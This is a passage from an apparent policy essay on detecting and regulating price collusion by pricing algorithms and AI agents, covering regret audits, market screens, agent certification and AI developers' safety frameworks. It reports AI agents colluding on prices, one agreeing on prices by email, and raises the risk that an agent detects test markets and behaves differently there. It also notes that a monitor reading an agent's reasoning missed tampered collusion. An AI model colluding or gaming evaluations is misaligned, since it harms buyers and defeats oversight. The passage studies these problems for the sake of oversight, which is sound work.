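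A monitor would have a harder job with a language model. RealPage's hard floor was a rule that a monitor could find in the code and ask the company to remove. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and no monitor can point to the ones that make it avoid a price war. The monitor would have to test how the model sets prices, and would need a log of which version each seller used and with what instructions.

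The duties the department imposed on landlords would carry over better. According to the Federal Register (2025), Cortland's settlement requires the company to stop using third-party pricing software or accept a compliance monitor. Greystar may not use software that relies on competitively sensitive data, according to a later notice in the Federal Register (2025). A seller always has its own records and can rewrite its agent's instructions or switch the agent off, no matter who developed the model.

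### Auditing one seller at a time

If competing sellers use models from different developers, an authority needs a method that doesn't depend on a common supplier. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes checking whether each seller's prices were in its own interest, given what its competitors charged. An auditor can check a seller using only that seller's records, without reading its code.

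The test measures regret, which is the extra profit the seller could have earned by charging something else. Take every round in which the seller charged a particular price, and replace that price with whichever other price would have earned the most across those rounds. Do the same for every price it used. In symbols, the regret is the largest value, over all ways σ of replacing prices, of the average across rounds of

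(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)

Here pₜ is the price in round t, c is the seller's cost, and xₜ(p) is the quantity the seller would have sold at price p if its competitors' prices had stayed the same. A seller passes if its regret shrinks towards zero as it learns.

In the two-seller market from the simulations, a seller has no regret if both charge the competitive price of 1.473. If both charge the monopoly price of 1.925, each earns 0.337 but could have earned 0.412 by charging 1.66, so each has a regret of 0.075 a round and fails the audit. They fail whether they feared a price war or had never discovered that undercutting is profitable, so an auditor doesn't have to settle the long dispute about whether learning programs really punish each other. The audit would also flag the DeepSeek sellers in Lee's market, because they undercut the Gemini sellers by less than the most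 profitable amount.

Hartline and colleagues use an example to show that a simpler test, comparing the seller's profit with what it could have earned by charging one price all the time, is too weak. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's value for each product is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose seller 2 charges 0.66, and seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at less than 0.5. Seller 1 charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

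Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per buyer and would have earned at most about 0.177 by charging any single price throughout, so it passes the simpler test. But it would have earned about 0.191 if it had charged 0.60 every time it charged 0.66, so it fails the stricter test, which checks each price separately.

The auditor also has to estimate sales at prices the seller didn't charge. In the original method, the seller's program must have some chance of charging each price in every round, and it must log those chances. If it charges 1.66 at random in 2 percent of rounds, the auditor counts each of those rounds as fifty. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) relaxes this requirement. If a shop never charges 3.00 because it prefers 2.99, the auditor assumes that 3.00 would have earned the highest profit consistent with the data. Buyers don't buy more when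 the price goes up, so the shop can't have missed much profit and can still pass the audit.

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) notes that a market is competitive if every seller in it passes this kind of test. If only one passes, prices can stay high. In the earlier example based on Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model, the learning program would pass the audit, but the seller that steered it towards high prices would fail, because it earned 0.37 a round when it could have earned almost 1 by always slightly undercutting its competitor.

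### What could go wrong with an audit?

The audit's most serious weakness is that a regulator rarely knows a seller's costs. Hartline and colleagues let a seller pass if its prices would be sensible for at least one cost in a plausible range. When both sellers charge 1.925, the price looks fully competitive to an auditor who believes each unit costs about 1.53 instead of 1. In the 2025 paper's simulations, Q-learning sellers with high prices failed when the auditor knew the cost fairly precisely, but passed when the range extended well above the true cost. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the industry, and perhaps requiring pricing programs to log the cost the seller entered.

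The audit also needs a lot of data, so it suits a busy online marketplace much better than a landlord that signs a few leases a month. It assumes the cost stays the same from round to round, which fits apartments and hotel rooms poorly because the value of keeping one empty for a later customer changes with the season.

A seller whose program is bad at pricing would fail too. Hartline and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because good programs are easy to obtain and a firm has no business reason to use a bad one. They may be right about large retailers, but a small shop might not know that its program is bad until the regulator tells it.

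Requiring the audit would also ban tacit collusion, which is currently lawful, so a legislature would have to decide to adopt the ban. Turner's objection to such a ban is weaker here, because a firm could comply by installing a program known to pass the audit.

Another option is to approve certain types of algorithm in advance. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that there are many possible algorithms and that programs can learn simple cooperative strategies that nobody wrote into them. An approved list would be hard to keep complete. Hartline and colleagues describe a variation by Chassang and Ortner that leaves the seller's program unchanged and attaches a second one, a "pricing wrapper," that keeps the combination's regret low.

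### Price screens and platform rules

An authority can also look for suspicious patterns across a whole market. Chassang and colleagues did this with procurement auctions, where the records show every firm's bid. They checked whether a firm would have gained by changing all its bids in the same proportion. If so, the firm was not bidding in its own immediate interest, which may mean it was cooperating with the others.

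Germany's public register of petrol prices makes a similar screen possible without help from any software company. The screen would be much more useful, though, with the census of pricing software that Clark and Ershov want.

High prices alone are a poor screen for collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* notes that many markets have high prices or stable market shares for unrelated reasons. An authority can use a screen to decide where to investigate, but a court should not punish sellers because of the result.

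An online marketplace is better placed than most authorities to detect and stop coordination, because it sees each seller's prices and sales, knows which products compete, and can change the rules without going to court. It could run regret audits, or give more prominence to a seller that cuts its price. Hartline and colleagues suggest that platforms such as Airbnb and eBay might want to audit the pricing programs they recommend, since recommending one known to produce high prices could make the platform liable for price fixing.

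But a marketplace may have little incentive to stop collusion. In the two-seller market, total sales revenue is about 1 percent higher at the monopoly price than at the competitive price, so a platform that takes a percentage of sales would gain slightly from collusion. A platform that also set its sellers' prices would itself become a shared vendor.

Garra tested three remedies that resemble what a regulator or platform might do, using pairs of DeepSeek agents with the prompts of Fish and colleagues. A written warning lowered prices, but not always to the competitive level. Making sellers pay expected damages, which grow with the overcharge, brought prices close to that level for agents with the cautious prompt. The strongest remedy was adding a third seller, an "active random entrant," which pushed prices below the competitive level for a market with such a seller. Before any remedy, only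 29 percent of runs with the aggressive prompt had prices above the competitive level, so the tests are most informative about the cautious prompt.

The success of damages fits a theory that Harrington published in 2005. Damages that rise with the overcharge give a cartel a reason to charge less in the long run, whereas a fixed fine does not, because it is the same whatever the cartel charges. The size of the penalty also matters. In the certification paper, a language model acting as a "warden" imposed fines worth a few percent of profit, and the average price fell only from 1.67 to 1.64. A real court would have to estimate the competitive price, which the simulations can calculate.

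### Testing agents before sellers use them

Audits and screens detect high prices after buyers have paid them. The certification paper, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, argues that AI agents which reason in writing should have to pass a behavioral test before they make market decisions. The authors don't design the full test, but they give principles for it:

- Examiners should keep the test markets off the public internet and replace them often, so that developers can't train a model for the exam.
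- They should judge an agent by its prices and profits, whatever it writes about its intentions.
- Each agent should face a variety of competitors, including copies of itself and programs known to collude or compete.
- The certificate should cover one set of instructions, and further training or added instructions should void it.

An agent would also have to price near the competitive level, because it can charge high prices and still earn low profits. When the researchers told a small model based on DeepSeek-R1 to avoid collusion, its profit index fell from 0.44 to 0.19, but its average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90. Buyers paid more, and the sellers lost so many customers that they earned less. Similar instructions worked better with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

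Another of the paper's experiments supports ignoring what an agent writes. The researchers moved the profit index from 0.01 to 0.78 by adjusting the small model's internal calculations while it reasoned. A second model read the reasoning and estimated the probability that the agent was colluding, but its estimate stayed between 32 and 34 percent. A panel of seven models did not detect the change either. This is good evidence that reading an agent's reasoning can miss collusion, at least when someone has tampered with the agent. It is weaker evidence about ordinary agents, because the written plans did affect prices in the experiment by Fish and colleagues.

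A certified agent might recognise a test market and price competitively there, but behave differently in a shop. The paper compares this risk to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. It proposes looking for signs of such behaviour in the model's internal calculations, but that method is new.

Certification would be especially difficult for cross-provider markets. Ten models make 55 possible pairs of sellers, counting each model paired with itself, and 715 possible markets of four sellers. Each new release adds more, so a certificate could go out of date because a different company updated its model. If a certificate covered only one set of instructions, shops would need a new one whenever they rewrote their prompt. A certificate covering any instructions would be weak evidence, because prices depend so much on the wording.

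Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, suggest lighter rules. Firms would disclose their prompts and whether their agents can see competitors' information, and would test several wordings in simulations before using one. In their test, two agents based on Google's Gemini chose how much of each of two products to make. The agents specialised completely within two rounds when the prompt was about efficiency, but only partly by round five when it was about dominating the market.

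That test was short, with ten rounds per prompt, and specialisation does not prove collusion. Disclosure would still help an investigator find out which sellers use the same model, but it would not show how the model will set prices.

### What developers' safety frameworks cover

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for before releasing a model. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and one for the automation of research. None of the four covers agents that coordinate in markets. Anthropic does write that the risk to the whole ecosystem is what matters, but it means that one developer's caution achieves little if others are careless, not that harm can arise when many agents interact.

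OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach when it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements. The second document covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control includes a model doing something on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Price fixing can also be a crime but isn't listed, so three agents that agreed by email on the price of bottled water, as in Andon Labs' simulation, would not meet this part of the definition.

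The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise focused on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment, and had no threshold for coordination between sellers' agents.

Usage policies, which tell customers what they may do with a model, are a more natural place for a rule on price fixing. Anthropic relies partly on its usage policy to address concerns outside its scaling policy. A general ban on illegal activity would cover a seller that asked a model to organise a cartel, but not sellers whose agents arrived at high prices without an agreement, because those sellers would have broken no law.

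### Should the frameworks cover price coordination?

A model's developer is better placed than its customers to test for coordination. A shop can check how its own agent sets prices, but it has no reason to pay for an experiment on what happens when every shop in town uses the same model. The developer can run that experiment before release and correct the model for everyone. Andon Labs' cartel counts show that such results are easy to publish for each model version, and a developer could include them in its system card, the report it issues with a new model.

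Inclusion might also have legal effects. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that these frameworks have served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so regulators may later ask about risks that developers now test for voluntarily.

Price coordination does not fit the frameworks' current purpose, however. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Coordination by pricing agents is plausible, and simulations can measure it. But sellers can lower a price again the next day, and the harm is far less severe than the catastrophes the frameworks describe. OpenAI's newer document sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. Calder-Wang and Kim's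 estimate of renters' losses from RealPage's software comes to more than $1 billion a year, but those losses were spread over millions of monthly payments. If developers lowered the threshold to include such harms, they would have to include many others, and might give less attention to the dangers they wrote the frameworks to address.

Developers are also badly placed to judge competition in other people's markets. They don't know sellers' costs, and to test a market where sellers use models from several providers, a developer would need its competitors' models. If developers agreed on how their models should set prices, prices could become more uniform, and the agreement itself could raise an antitrust problem.

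Rules and penalties therefore fit better under competition law. An authority can demand records from every seller in a market, whichever models they use, and courts can award damages to buyers. Developers would still have to supply test results and keep a record of model versions, because an authority can't reconstruct either afterwards. But American law mostly requires an agreement, so although the authority has the best access to evidence, it has little power over sellers that never made one.
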